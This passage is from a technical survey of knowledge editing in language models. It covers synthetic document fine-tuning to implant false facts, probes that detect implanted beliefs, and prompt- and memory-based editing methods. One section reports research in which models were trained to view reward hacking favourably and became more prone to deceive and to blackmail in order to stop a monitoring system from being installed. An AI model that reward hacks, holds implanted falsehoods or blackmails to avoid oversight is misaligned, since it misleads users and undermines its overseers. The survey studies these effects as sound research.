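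Models trained with synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) mostly kept to the implanted fact unless it was egregiously false, while prompted models often abandoned it. After the warning about fine-tuning, the SDF model for the Kansas fact repeated the false result with its invented details, but the prompted and AlphaEdit models gave the real result.

The egregious facts show that a model can use a fact in one setting and reject it in another. The model trained on inverse-cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

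A model could pass many of these tests by playing along with a false premise. To check for this, Slocum and colleagues told an unmodified model to pretend that the facts were true. It scored well on direct questions but poorly when told to examine its own reasoning. They also wrote scenarios in which answering according to the false fact would harm someone. On subtle facts and events before the cutoff, the pretending model gave the harmful answer far less often than the SDF models.

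More time to reason made almost no difference. In tests of six implanted facts, Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, used up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning before each answer. It changed its position during that reasoning at most 10% of the time. The model had probably never been trained to question facts of this kind, so later models may behave differently.

Contradictory evidence weakened implanted facts more than argument did. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true facts, SDF models used the implanted fact much less often. This may reflect how strongly models rely on text in their context, since the unmodified model also moved towards the false fact when a search returned the false account. Whatever the reason, an SDF model that can search the web may stop using an implanted falsehood soon after looking it up.

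Slocum and colleagues also examined the models' internal states with probes, which are linear classifiers trained to separate true statements from false ones. They trained the first probe on simple statements about what category a named thing belongs to, such as that a particular airline is a company. When they applied it to the implanted facts, it usually classified the false version as true and the true version as false, whether the facts had been implanted by prompting or by SDF. The most egregious facts were again an exception.

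Their second probe detected implanted falsehoods more reliably. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 subjects on which they had implanted nothing, and trained a probe on 59 of these 60 subjects at a time, testing it on the one left out. The probe detected most of the falsehoods but missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

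A probe can succeed for reasons unrelated to truth. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" and "unexpected" much more often than web pages do, and the second probe relied partly on features linked to how unusual something is. Telling the model that writes the documents not to present the fact as surprising would remove this clue.

### What matters in the documents

The most informative experiment held the corpus at 40,000 texts and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, every text was a paraphrase of the world description. Scores on direct questions barely changed across corpora, but scores on tests of indirect use rose substantially with document variety. Slocum and colleagues conclude that varied documents force the model to connect the fact with the rest of its knowledge. A simpler explanation is that thousands of varied documents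 state many of the consequences that the tests cover. Shi found that CaKE's gains on multi-hop questions came from answers already in its training text, and the same could be true of some of SDF's gains.

Other changes to the documents had these effects:

- Making them more consistent with the world description, and having them state the fact more directly, helped a great deal.
- Making them more realistic helped much less.
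- Replacing invented experts and institutions with well-known ones, or removing them altogether, made no clear difference.
- One round of revision helped, but a second did not.
- Plain explanatory text did worse than documents with the same total number of tokens.

Adding warnings to the documents had little effect on how well most facts were implanted. The researchers put a notice at the top of each document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. In another version, the notice also listed the false claims. Only the egregious facts became harder to implant. The unmodified model could recognize the documents as untrustworthy when asked, but training on them still changed its answers.

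An instruction to pretend did keep a model from adopting false facts. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which a system prompt called the facts false and told the model to act as if they were true. Once they removed that prompt, the model no longer gave the false answers. They attribute this to the training changing how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. The same instruction was less effective at the top of a document.

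**Number of documents.** The researchers trained on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Models usually began to answer in line with the false fact between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. More documents continued to help with egregious facts and harder tests. For plausible facts, repeating a small set also worked if the total number of training steps stayed the same. Writing 2,000 documents instead of 40,000 would cost about $4 instead of $80. But for an egregious claim about programmers' comments, the same change lowered the share of open-ended answers that matched the claim from 80% to 50%.

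Before training, the researchers gave the model two-option questions and recorded the probability it assigned to the false option. This probability predicted how well SDF later implanted each fact, with an r² near 0.6 on most tests. The model's ratings of each fact's plausibility from 1 to 10 were a weaker predictor.

The Melbourne edit contradicts basic geography, so the bare claim would probably behave like an egregious fact. The edit should be easier to implant if, in the world description, Parliament moves the capital after the model's training data ends, because the model can then keep what it learned about Canberra's past.

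Training on synthetic conversations worked as well as training on documents, provided the loss covered the user's messages as well as the assistant's replies. Computing the loss only on the replies, as is usual for chat training, made the fact harder to implant. The researchers used conversations for the GPT-4.1 models because OpenAI's fine-tuning service didn't accept plain documents. SDF worked especially well on the largest GPT-4.1 model.

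Models trained with SDF on English documents alone agreed with the implanted facts just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English. In tests of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models from one billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models accepted the facts at least as often as smaller ones.

### Salience, or bringing up the fact where it doesn't belong

The usual specificity questions check whether a model still gives the right answer about New Zealand's capital. Even when it does, SDF can make the model bring up the implanted fact where it doesn't belong. Asked for tips on visiting Wellington, for example, it might add that Australia has moved its government to Melbourne. Salience is how readily a model brings up an implanted fact, whether or not it is relevant.

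One of Slocum and colleagues' models learned a false account of the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When the model was asked what to consider before choosing a career in healthcare policy, its answer included Relyvrio as an example.

The next-token loss explains why this happens. At the start of a document, the model has to predict the first words without any context. If most training documents are about Relyvrio, the model can lower its loss by making Relyvrio more likely everywhere. The effect is visible in Qwen3-1.7B's internal states. When the researchers averaged the changes SDF caused in these states across 2,000 unrelated web pages, the average clearly reflected the implanted fact.

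Mixing in ordinary web pages makes it less useful for the model to assume that every document is about Relyvrio. The marker is a better signal, because the model can learn that documents about Relyvrio follow the marker, which users never type. The researchers exclude the marker from the loss so that the model doesn't learn to produce it.

Both remedies reduced unwanted mentions, and the marker helped more. Combining them worked best and only slightly weakened the model's acceptance of the fact. Also training the model to predict the marker weakened acceptance, especially on causal questions. Cutting the corpus from 40,000 documents to 8,000 also reduced unwanted mentions but weakened acceptance. Even with both remedies, the models brought up the implanted subject somewhat more often than the unmodified model did.

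When the researchers told models that they had recently been trained on false information and asked what it was, the models sometimes named the implanted fact. But they named it about as often when asked which *true* information they had been trained on. The fact was salient, but the models had not necessarily recognized it as false.

Researchers who use SDF to build safety evaluations often want the implanted fact to be more salient, because a model may answer direct questions about it correctly and then ignore it in a task where it should change what the model does. In 2026 work with OpenAI's gpt-oss models, one team dropped the marker, and in some experiments the web pages too, so that the model would use the fact without a trigger. The team also tried writing documents that resemble the test setting and putting the test's own prompt before each document. These last two changes can make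 a model use the fact more often, but they also make the training text more like the test, so a higher score is weaker evidence of generalization.

The side effects depended on the model. Between 2% and 10% of replies from gpt-oss-120b trailed off into random tokens or text that looked like a web document, while Kimi K2.5 almost never did this. Some of the trained models also scored lower on tests of instruction following and general knowledge. Training a finished chat model on plain documents can teach it to stop behaving like a chat model, whatever the documents are about, so the missing marker and web pages may not have caused these side effects.

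### How far the change spreads

Slocum and colleagues tested whether the model used the fact in tasks where it was relevant. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* instead measured changes in a model's internal estimate of whether related statements were true. The study trained Llama 3 models with three and eight billion weights on synthetic documents for three false facts. It then used a probe to get this estimate for the fact itself and for 20 statements that the fact should make more likely. For example, if astronomers had discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024, schools would probably have updated their science lessons in 2025.

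The table shows the average change in the probe's estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Implanted fact | 3B: the fact | 3B: related statements | 8B: the fact | 8B: related statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | +0.53 | +0.27 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| A new dwarf planet | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Arithmetic depends on location | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

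In the larger model, only the arithmetic fact clearly spread to related statements. All three facts spread in the smaller model, but its estimates of unrelated statements also changed more. The planet result is hard to interpret because both models already rated that fact as very likely.

The same study found that ordinary true and false statements became harder for the probe to tell apart. In the 8B model, the gap between the probe's average scores for the two fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. The study attributes this to training on falsehoods, because training on two sets of ordinary conversations left the gap almost unchanged. But training on mathematics problems lowered it to 0.75, which is within the range for false facts. Synthetic documents about true facts would be a fairer control because they would share the style of the SDF documents without their false content.

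*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at ICML 2026, found even less spread. It used SDF to implant information about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The models' attitudes changed on questions directly about these subjects, but not on loosely related questions or in downstream tasks. Training on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative views had a wider effect. The change in views shrank as questions moved further from politics, but the training still affected results on a downstream test of gender bias.

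These results are compatible with Slocum and colleagues' findings. A model writing code for a smart oven has to set a temperature, so it must use what it has learned about baking. But a model could accept every implanted claim about factory farming and still answer a loosely related question as it did before.

### Effects on later training

An implanted belief might also shape what a model learns afterwards. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested this with reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Models that learn to reward hack during training can start to behave badly in unrelated situations, for example by deceiving users. Earlier work found that describing the hacking as acceptable in the training prompt can prevent this wider effect. Jose and Stastny tested whether SDF before that training could also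 prevent it.

They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, describing a world in which reward hacking helps developers find and fix flaws. They followed Slocum and colleagues' recipe, including the marker and an equal number of web pages. The trained model seemed to have adopted this belief, since it described reward hacking favourably, applied the idea in related tasks and defended it in debate.

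The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. It could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into its code. They averaged ten measures of bad behaviour into a score from 0 to 1. Runs that started from the SDF model scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for runs that started from the unmodified model, so SDF seems to have made the problem worse. The prompt kept scores close to those of models that had never learned to hack.

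Some of that gap existed before the reinforcement learning. SDF alone raised the model's score from about 0 to about 0.9 on a test in which it could use blackmail to stop the installation of a system that would monitor it. With that test excluded, reinforcement learning raised the SDF model's average from 0.298 to 0.432 and the unmodified model's from 0.265 to 0.298, so SDF still made the later training more harmful.

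In a second experiment, by contrast, an implanted link did guide what the model learned next. About 19,000 documents described a link between reward hacking and judging actions by their consequences, a link that the unmodified model didn't show. Neither these documents nor reward-hacking training changed the model's moral reasoning much alone, but the two together made its answers to moral dilemmas noticeably more consequence-based.

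Jose and Stastny conclude that, at this scale, SDF can add an association but has trouble overriding an existing one. The experiments used one model and one set of coding problems, and pretraining text may tie reward hacking to bad behaviour unusually closely. Approval of a practice also differs from a fact such as which city is a capital. Still, the Melbourne edit has to override what the model learned about Canberra, so passing every question about Melbourne wouldn't guarantee that later training builds on the implanted fact.

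### Telling real things from invented ones

SDF can also change a model's answers on topics unrelated to the documents. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) gave models the text "Is Harry Potter real or fictional? It is" and measured the probability that the next word was "real". They did the same with other names from fiction, names they had made up and names of real things.

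Nutter and colleagues first tested Qwen3-14B after training it on documents about AI models with hidden habits, such as promoting themselves. The probability the model gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%. For the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, it rose from 3% to 53%. They call this effect reality drift.

They then implanted five false facts in the same model. In the table, the gap is the average probability of "real" for real things minus the average for made-up ones. The last column measures how firmly the model prefers one item over another across many pairs, and this score falls when the model's preferences become inconsistent. All scores are out of 100.

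| Training | Acceptance of the false facts | Benchmarks | Gap, real minus made-up | Firmness of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 | 65.3 |
| SDF on the chat model | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| SDF on the chat model, stopped earlier | 84.2 | 66.3 | 60.3 | 33.1 |
| Grafting | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 60.1 |

Grafting is the paper's remedy. Developers usually make a chat model in two stages, first pretraining a base model on text and then training it further to follow instructions. SDF normally comes last, when training on plain documents can disturb what the model learned in the second stage. Nutter and colleagues instead train the LoRA matrices on the base model and add the resulting change, Δ, to the finished chat model:

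θ_chat + Δ = θ_base + Δ + (θ_chat − θ_base).

The right-hand side describes a model that learned the documents first and then received the original instruction training, assuming the two changes don't affect each other. On the five facts, grafting prevented about two-thirds of the loss in the gap and nearly all the loss on benchmarks. Stopping ordinary SDF earlier, when acceptance was close to grafting's, didn't help, so grafting's advantage doesn't come only from implanting the facts less strongly.

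A further experiment supports the explanation that the order of training matters. When the researchers trained a base model on synthetic documents and then instruction-trained it themselves, the probability of "real" for made-up names was only five points higher than in a control model. When they trained on the documents after instruction training, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 82% to 3%, while the grafted model scored 65%. The damage may have been so severe because this version changed all the weights instead of using LoRA.

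Grafting requires access to the base model's weights, and the grafted model may show the effects of training less strongly. In Llama 3.3 70B, scores for the hidden habits were 32 points lower with grafting than with ordinary SDF.

The marker from Slocum and colleagues' recipe also reduces reality drift. It lowered the probability of "real" for made-up names from 58.8% to 27.7%. The unmodified model's gap of about 87 points implies a probability of at most about 13%, so the marker removed at most about two-thirds of the increase. Nutter and colleagues' claim that it largely removes the problem is therefore generous. The marker also weakened the trained habits by about 13 points.

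Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found the same kind of drift in Qwen3-8B after ordinary SDF on single facts. A model they had trained to accept any fact placed in its prompt drifted less.

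## Supplying the fact in the prompt or from a memory

In-context editing leaves the model's weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt, as in "The capital of Australia is Melbourne. Which river runs through Australia's capital?"

A language model's attention layers pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. If a prompt says that Australia's capital is Melbourne, these layers can carry "Melbourne" to the phrase "Australia's capital" in the next sentence. Later layers can then recall the river as they would for any question about Melbourne, because the weights already link Melbourne to the Yarra. In Shi's experiments, by contrast, training on paraphrases left the model's internal state at such a phrase no closer to the new entity than before.

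A weight editor replaces the model p with an edited model p′, which answers a question x using p′(y | x). In-context editing keeps p and uses p(y | f, x), where f is the fact. In-context editing works well enough that research on trained editors such as PropMEND uses a prepended fact as a baseline. Specificity is harder, because a model with "Melbourne" in its prompt may also give it as the capital of New Zealand.

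### Demonstrations in the prompt

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, tried to teach the model when to use the supplied fact. Their method, IKE, puts 32 worked examples before the real edit and question. Each example has its own new fact, a question and the right answer, and there are three kinds:

| Kind | New fact in the example | Question | Answer |
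|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | The capital of Kenya is Mombasa | The capital of Kenya is … | Mombasa |
| Update | The capital of Kenya is Mombasa | Which city is Kenya's capital? | Mombasa |
| Retain | The capital of Kenya is Mombasa | What is the capital of Peru? | Lima |

IKE picks the examples from the nearly 20,000 CounterFact records outside the test set. A sentence encoder turns each record into a vector, and IKE takes the 32 records with the highest cosine similarity to the real edit. The most similar one goes last, next to the real question.

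The table gives CounterFact scores. Unedited GPT-J scores 83.2% on specificity.

| Model and method | Edit success | Paraphrase success | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, fact alone | 99.7% | 91.0% | 37.9% |
| GPT-J, IKE | 100% | 95.2% | 77.0% |
| … without update examples | 100% | 73.8% | 83.4% |
| … without retain examples | 100% | 99.8% | 11.5% |
| … with randomly chosen examples | 100% | 95.8% | 45.0% |
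| GPT-J, ROME | 100% | 99.6% | 78.5% |
| OPT-175B, fact alone | 99.6% | 94.1% | 32.3% |
| OPT-175B, IKE | 100% | 98.8% | 85.1% |

Without retain examples, specificity falls well below its level with the fact alone, because every remaining example teaches the model to answer according to the new fact. Zheng and colleagues report a 30-point gain in specificity over ROME, but that figure compares average probability margins, and ROME was slightly ahead on the usual specificity score.

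Zheng and colleagues also tested other facts about the edited subject, which CounterFact's specificity questions leave out. They divided the new answer's probability on the edited relation by its average probability on other relations. A ratio near 1 means that the model is about as likely to give the new answer to other questions about the subject as to the edited one. The ratio was below 1.1 for 24.1% of ROME's edits, 1.7% of IKE's and 1.0% of edits made by putting only the new fact in the prompt. Prompting clearly did better than ROME on this test, even without IKE's examples.

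These models date from 2022 or earlier. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested IKE on Llama-2-7B with zsRE and reported 99% on paraphrases, 64% on specificity and 71% on questions that require reasoning from the edit. Newer work tries to choose better examples. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) trains a retriever to pick the retain examples for each edit. In one of its cases, IKE's fixed examples worked for the original question but failed for a paraphrase. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the same three kinds of example and optimizes reliability, generality and specificity together as competing goals.

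### A memory with a scope classifier

A prompt has room for only so many facts, and most of them are irrelevant to any one question. Retrieval-based editing stores the edits outside the model and fetches those that seem relevant. An early version is SERAC, which Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, built from three parts around an unchanged base model:

- a memory that holds the text of each edit
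- a scope classifier g, which estimates the probability that an edit z affects the answer to a question x
- a separate answering model h, which reads the edit and the question together

SERAC finds the stored edit z\* with the highest score and then answers with

h(z\*, x) if g(z\*, x) ≥ 0.5, and with the base model otherwise.

The two networks train separately on a dataset of example edits. The classifier learns to predict whether an edit affects a question. The answering model learns to produce the right answer given an edit and a question it affects.

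Specificity therefore depends on the classifier. The table shows how often each part was right on a question-answering test with ten edits in memory. The hard questions that an edit affects include reversals and true/false questions, while the hard questions it doesn't affect only resemble the edit.

| Questions | Classifier | Answering model |
|---|---|---|
| Edit applies, easy | 98.5% | 99.6% |
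| Edit applies, hard | 85.5% | 98.7% |
| Edit doesn't apply, easy | 99.6% | 12.3% |
| Edit doesn't apply, hard | 96.7% | 4.2% |

When the classifier sends an unrelated question to the answering model, the reply is nearly always wrong. On a fact-checking task with many similar numbers, such as death counts of 105,000 and 111,000, the classifier correctly identified only 70.6% of the hard questions that an edit didn't affect.

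The full SERAC system answered 91.3% of the affected questions correctly on the harder question-answering test, compared with 51.5% for the best alternative. It changed 2.8% of the answers it should have left alone. Most of the other editors in the comparison changed the model's weights, by fine-tuning or other means. Two of them nearly failed when Mitchell and colleagues applied 75 edits together, while SERAC hardly got worse.

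The test has no questions like the river one, which requires the answering model to know a fact about Melbourne. Its answers follow from the edit sentence alone. The answering model was T5-small, much smaller than the T5-large model it was overriding, so knowledge in the larger model would go unused. Mitchell and colleagues also tried giving the fetched edit to T5-large, but it scored only 27.8%. Later models follow their prompts much better, and most later methods give the edit to the main model.

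### MeLLo's step-by-step check

*MQuAKE* introduced a benchmark and a method called MeLLo. MeLLo needs no training and uses only a prompt with worked examples and an off-the-shelf retriever that turns sentences into vectors. The model splits a question into sub-questions and gives a tentative answer to each. For each sub-question, MeLLo retrieves the closest stored edit, and the model checks whether that edit contradicts its tentative answer. If so, the model takes the answer from the edit.

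For the river question, a successful run would look like this:

| Step | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-question | What is the capital of Australia? | Which river runs through Melbourne? |
| Tentative answer | Canberra | The Yarra |
| Closest stored edit | The capital of Australia is Melbourne | The capital of Australia is Melbourne |
| Does it contradict the answer? | Yes | No |
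| Answer kept | Melbourne | The Yarra |

The retriever always returns something, even when no edit is relevant, so the second round depends on the model ignoring irrelevant results.

In 2024 the team corrected its test set of 3,000 counterfactual cases to remove conflicts between edits. On the corrected set, MeLLo on GPT-J got 38.9% of cases right when the memory held the edits for one case, compared with 11.8% for MEMIT. On GPT-3.5, MeLLo got 52.1%, but this fell to 30.9% when the memory held the edits for all 3,000 cases. With more edits stored, more sentences resemble a given sub-question, and a case can need up to four edits. On real changes over time, where each case needs only one edit, MeLLo's accuracy on GPT-3.5 fell much less, from 91.1% to 85.5%.

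### When the search misses the edit

Suppose the model doesn't split the river question and instead generates the sub-question "Which river runs through the Australian capital?", with the tentative answer "the Molonglo". The retriever may then retrieve an edit saying that the Danube runs through Prague, because that edit is closer to the sub-question than the one about Melbourne. The Danube edit doesn't contradict the Molonglo answer, so the model keeps its answer, and the Melbourne edit is never retrieved even though it is in memory.

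Liu and colleagues call this edit skipping in their paper on guided decomposition. It can happen when a sub-question covers too much. If a model generates the sub-question "Who is the First Lady of the United States?", it may answer directly and miss an edit that changes the president. Edit skipping can also happen when a sub-question is too narrow. In one case, the edit placed Los Angeles in Asia, but the model generated a sub-question about which state the city was in, so the edit had no effect.

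Their method, IRAKE, searches the memory before splitting the question. It fetches the three edits most similar to the whole question, and the model picks the most useful one. The prompt shows the question that edit answers, here "What is the capital of Australia?", to guide the split. It leaves out the edited answer because Liu and colleagues worried that a statement contradicting the model's knowledge would disrupt its reasoning. IRAKE also supplies the steps from a similar solved question. If it reaches an answer without using an edit since the last guided step, it goes back and tries again without guidance.

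The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on a filtered version of MQuAKE, with all edits stored in memory at once. DeepEdit constrains each reasoning step, and PokeMQA uses a trained classifier to decide whether an edit applies.

| Method | Cases correct | Cases with the right steps | Time per case | Prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 14.3% | 7.3% | 7.2 s | 756 tokens |
| DeepEdit | 17.8% | 9.5% | 18.1 s | 1,254 tokens |
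| PokeMQA | 36.8% | 25.0% | 5.4 s | 589 tokens |
| IRAKE | 55.2% | 44.8% | 14.6 s | 1,859 tokens |

IRAKE's accuracy fell to 42.1% without the guidance from edits and to 51.6% without the solved questions. The solved questions come from the same benchmark as the test, so they might help less on other benchmarks.

A model can also write the right sub-questions in the wrong order. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* introduces CHECK, which catches some of these mistakes by labelling each relation's input and output as a person, place or thing. If the output of one step doesn't fit the input of the next, CHECK reorders the steps or prompts the model for new ones. The paper reports an average accuracy gain of 22.8% over similar methods. For the river question, CHECK would catch a model that looks for Australia's river first and the river's capital second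 if rivers are labelled as things, but not if they are labelled as places, because both orders would then pass.

Another approach replaces the list of edit sentences with a knowledge graph, a network of entities linked by relations. In *Consistency-Aware Parameter-Preserving Knowledge Editing Framework for Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Deng, Han and colleagues (2025) keep the original facts in a base graph and each case's edits in a separate layer on top. The system looks up a sub-question in the edit layer if its subject or relation appears there, and otherwise in the base graph. On Llama-2-7B, accuracy was 78.0% with one case's edits and 78.4% with every case's edits. MeLLo's accuracy fell from 33.6% to 17.3%, and that of an earlier method with a single shared graph fell from 66.8% to 48.3%.

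The flat result assumes that the system knows which edits belong to each question and hides the rest, which may not be true in real deployments. K-pop can come from Turkey in one case and Germany in another without either edit affecting the other. This suits a service that keeps each customer's edits apart, but it doesn't show that one user could store thousands of edits and have them all apply together. With all edits stored, turning off the separate updates lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by only about five points, but the search stage also uses the list of edits for the case at hand, and removing that stage reduced accuracy from 79% to 52%.

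### Questions that branch

Each MQuAKE question forms a single chain, while Cheng and colleagues tested questions whose parts the model must combine. One asks where the films *Christine* and *Pacific Heights* were both shot, after an edit adds San Francisco and New York to *Christine*'s original location, Los Angeles. *Pacific Heights* was shot in San Francisco and Los Angeles, so the answer changes from Los Angeles alone to both cities. The score averages how many new items the model adds and how many old ones it keeps.

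The table gives this score with one edit and with 3,000. MEMIT can't edit the GPT models because they are available only through an interface that doesn't expose their weights.

| Model | MeLLo | PokeMQA | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.8% / 1.4% | 3.1% / 0.7% | 22.4% / 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.6% / 10.8% | 13.5% / 7.1% | 28.6% / 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% / 11.6% | 13.3% / 10.1% | 19.1% / 17.1% |
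| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 47.1% / 35.6% | 24.2% / 21.2% | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.6% / 20.5% | 39.5% / 31.7% | – |

The paper's abstract attributes the 39.5% on GPT-4o mini to MeLLo, but that score belongs to PokeMQA. No method does well, and the best memory method depends on the model.

With MeLLo's original prompt, the model sometimes skipped the step of finding what two lists have in common. None of the prompt's worked examples included that step, so the model had no pattern to follow.

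Cheng and colleagues attribute MEMIT's surprising lead on small models with one edit to overfitting, because the edited model answers any related question with the new items and so gets credit for adding them. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, since on Qwen2.5-3B MEMIT also kept far more of the old items than MeLLo (23.9% against 2.3%). The paper also reports that small models had trouble with MeLLo's long instructions, which probably explains much of the gap.

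### Training models to reason from supplied edits

Instead of guiding a model with long prompts, researchers can train it once to reason from whatever edits it receives. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Reason-KE++*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to do this in a single reply. The model restates the relevant edit, splits the question into parts, answers them in order and gives a final answer. It first learned this format from 718 worked examples, then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

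R = α · R_process + (1 − α) · R_outcome.

R_outcome scores the final answer. R_process scores the number of sub-questions, their similarity to reference sub-questions and the answers to them. A badly formatted reply gets −1.

The test prompts for Reason-KE++ contained the edits that each MQuAKE question needed, sometimes with irrelevant edits added. On four-hop questions, its accuracy fell from 98.8% with no irrelevant edits to 88.0% with four. The accuracy of EditCoT, a method that revises the model's written reasoning to fit an edit, fell from 67.5% to 30.1%. On two-hop questions, Reason-KE++'s accuracy barely changed, falling from 98.9% to 97.8%.

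These scores are inflated because in 1,852 of the 3,000 cases, the final answer is itself the new object in one of the supplied edits, so the model can find it in the prompt. Reason-KE++ got 98.3% of those cases right with four distracting edits, which Wu and colleagues present as evidence that the model isn't relying on a shortcut. Together with the scores for all 3,000 cases, that figure implies an accuracy of only about 85% on the rest.

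The paper's most useful result concerns the reward. The table averages over the different numbers of distracting edits.

| Training | Final answer correct | Right number of steps | Intermediate answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 81.9% | 21.1% | 14.1% |
| … plus reward for the final answer | 94.7% | 19.0% | 16.3% |
| … plus rewards for format and steps | 95.5% | 94.9% | 87.2% |

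Rewarding only the final answer produced nearly all the gain in final answers but left the written steps as poor as before, which a test of answers alone would miss. Only 21.1% of replies had the right number of steps before the outcome reward was applied, so the reasoning was already poor, although Wu and colleagues say that the reward makes it collapse. A missing step also doesn't prove that the model ignored an edit, since it may have worked the step out without writing it down.

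The main example of unfaithful reasoning is also debatable. After an edit made NASA the manufacturer of the Volkswagen Caddy, an earlier version of the method placed the manufacturer's headquarters in Houston instead of Washington. The model had used the edit correctly but was wrong about where NASA has its headquarters, which the edit didn't cover.

*Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, April 2026) added retrieval and edits written as ordinary articles. Its method, CoT2Edit, starts with about 3,000 MQuAKE items, for which another language model writes the reasoning. The researchers discard reasoning that leads to a wrong answer and train the model on the rest. They then use reinforcement learning on these items and about 10,000 generated ones, rewarding the right answer and the right format. When a question arrives, a retriever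 fetches the closest stored edit, and the model reasons from it.

On Llama-3-8B, the results were:

| Method | zsRE paraphrases | zsRE specificity | CounterFact paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| IKE | 68.1% | 100% | 74.3% |
| EditCoT | 83.6% | 100% | 87.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 79.4% | 30.7% | 81.8% |
| CoT2Edit | 92.1% | 73.1% | 89.5% |

CoT2Edit generalizes best here but changes more unrelated answers than the other prompt-based methods. Training a model to rely on supplied edits may also make it use them when they're irrelevant. The size of this effect is uncertain, because IKE's 100% specificity in Fu and colleagues' tests conflicts with the 64% from the 2025 unlearning study. IKE and EditCoT both scored exactly 100% on all three models that Fu and colleagues tested, so they may not have shown the models an irrelevant edit when they measured specificity.

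Training accounts for much of CoT2Edit's success. Without it, the same system passed only 50.5% of CounterFact's paraphrases. The trained model also handled edits written as articles, on which the locate-then-edit methods scored zero because they need a subject, a relation and an object. One of the benchmarks that Fu and colleagues describe as unseen, MQuAKE, also supplied training data. Edits that change the model's opinion of a topic are a better test of transfer because its training included none. On these, CoT2Edit scored 87.3% with 1,000 edits and 85.2% with 10,000, while AlphaEdit fell from 76.1% to 53.1%.

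### The costs of an external memory

Changing the weights takes compute once, whereas a prompt or memory adds work to every question. IKE puts 32 examples before each question, and MeLLo runs a search and a check for each step. Fu and colleagues timed several methods on ten edits with Llama-3-8B. AlphaEdit took 199 seconds to change the model, while IKE and CoT2Edit required no editing time. Answering took 1.6 seconds with AlphaEdit, 1.7 with IKE, 1.9 with CoT2Edit and 4.1 with EditCoT. CoT2Edit's initial training took up to four hours, but new edits don't require repeating it.

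Edits take up little space, about three kilobytes each in SERAC, although Mitchell and colleagues note that a memory under constant editing can grow without limit. The larger problem is finding the right edit among many, and how quickly this gets harder depends on the questions. The opinion edits and the questions about them both name the topic, so the search is easy even with 10,000 edits in memory. MQuAKE's questions often don't name the subject of the edit needed to answer them, and MeLLo's accuracy on GPT-3.5 fell by two-fifths as the memory grew.

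The diplomat's trip would be even harder to handle, because a request to plan visits to foreign embassies in Australia doesn't mention the capital, and a retriever that compares sentences might not return the Melbourne edit. If the model didn't look up where the embassies are, it would book a hotel in Canberra. Keeping the fact permanently in the prompt avoids the search, but the prompt can hold only so many facts, and models tend to abandon prompted facts when someone challenges them.

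Finally, the fact lasts only as long as the memory. Deleting the Melbourne sentence immediately makes the model answer Canberra again, which is useful when an edit turns out to be wrong. But anyone who copies the model's weights without the memory gets a model without the edit.

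## Training one model to accept any fact placed in its prompt

A model told in its prompt that the capital of Australia is Melbourne may go back to Canberra as soon as a user objects. SDF makes a fact more durable, but each new fact needs its own documents and training run. Sutradhar and Roger wanted to combine the two approaches, so that a new fact would need only a new prompt. They trained one model on documents about many false facts, with each document's fact in the prompt before it, and call this prompt-conditioned SDF. It is intended for safety tests, where a researcher might want a model to accept, for example, that nobody is testing it.

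*Learning to Edit* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had earlier trained models once to handle any later edit. It fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter chat models on 60,000 examples, which included questions that an edit affects and questions it doesn't, shown both with and without the edit in the prompt. With the edit in its prompt, LLaMA2-Chat-7B scored 49% on questions about the edit's consequences before this fine-tuning and 87% after. The test questions came from some of the same datasets as the training examples, which probably helped. The models learned to apply edits that the prompt labelled as updated information, whereas Sutradhar and Roger wanted the model to treat the fact as something it already knew.

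### What the model trains on

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 10,280 false facts in 31 subject areas, spread evenly over Slocum and colleagues' four categories of plausibility. The main training set used 1,025 of them, with about 500 documents each. Every example starts with a system prompt that holds the fact inside a tag, and the document follows. If f is that system prompt and x₁ … xₙ are the document's tokens, the loss is

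L = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | f, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁).

The tagged fact f replaces the fixed marker m from Slocum and colleagues' recipe. Neither has its own term in the loss, but f, unlike m, specifies what is true in each document.

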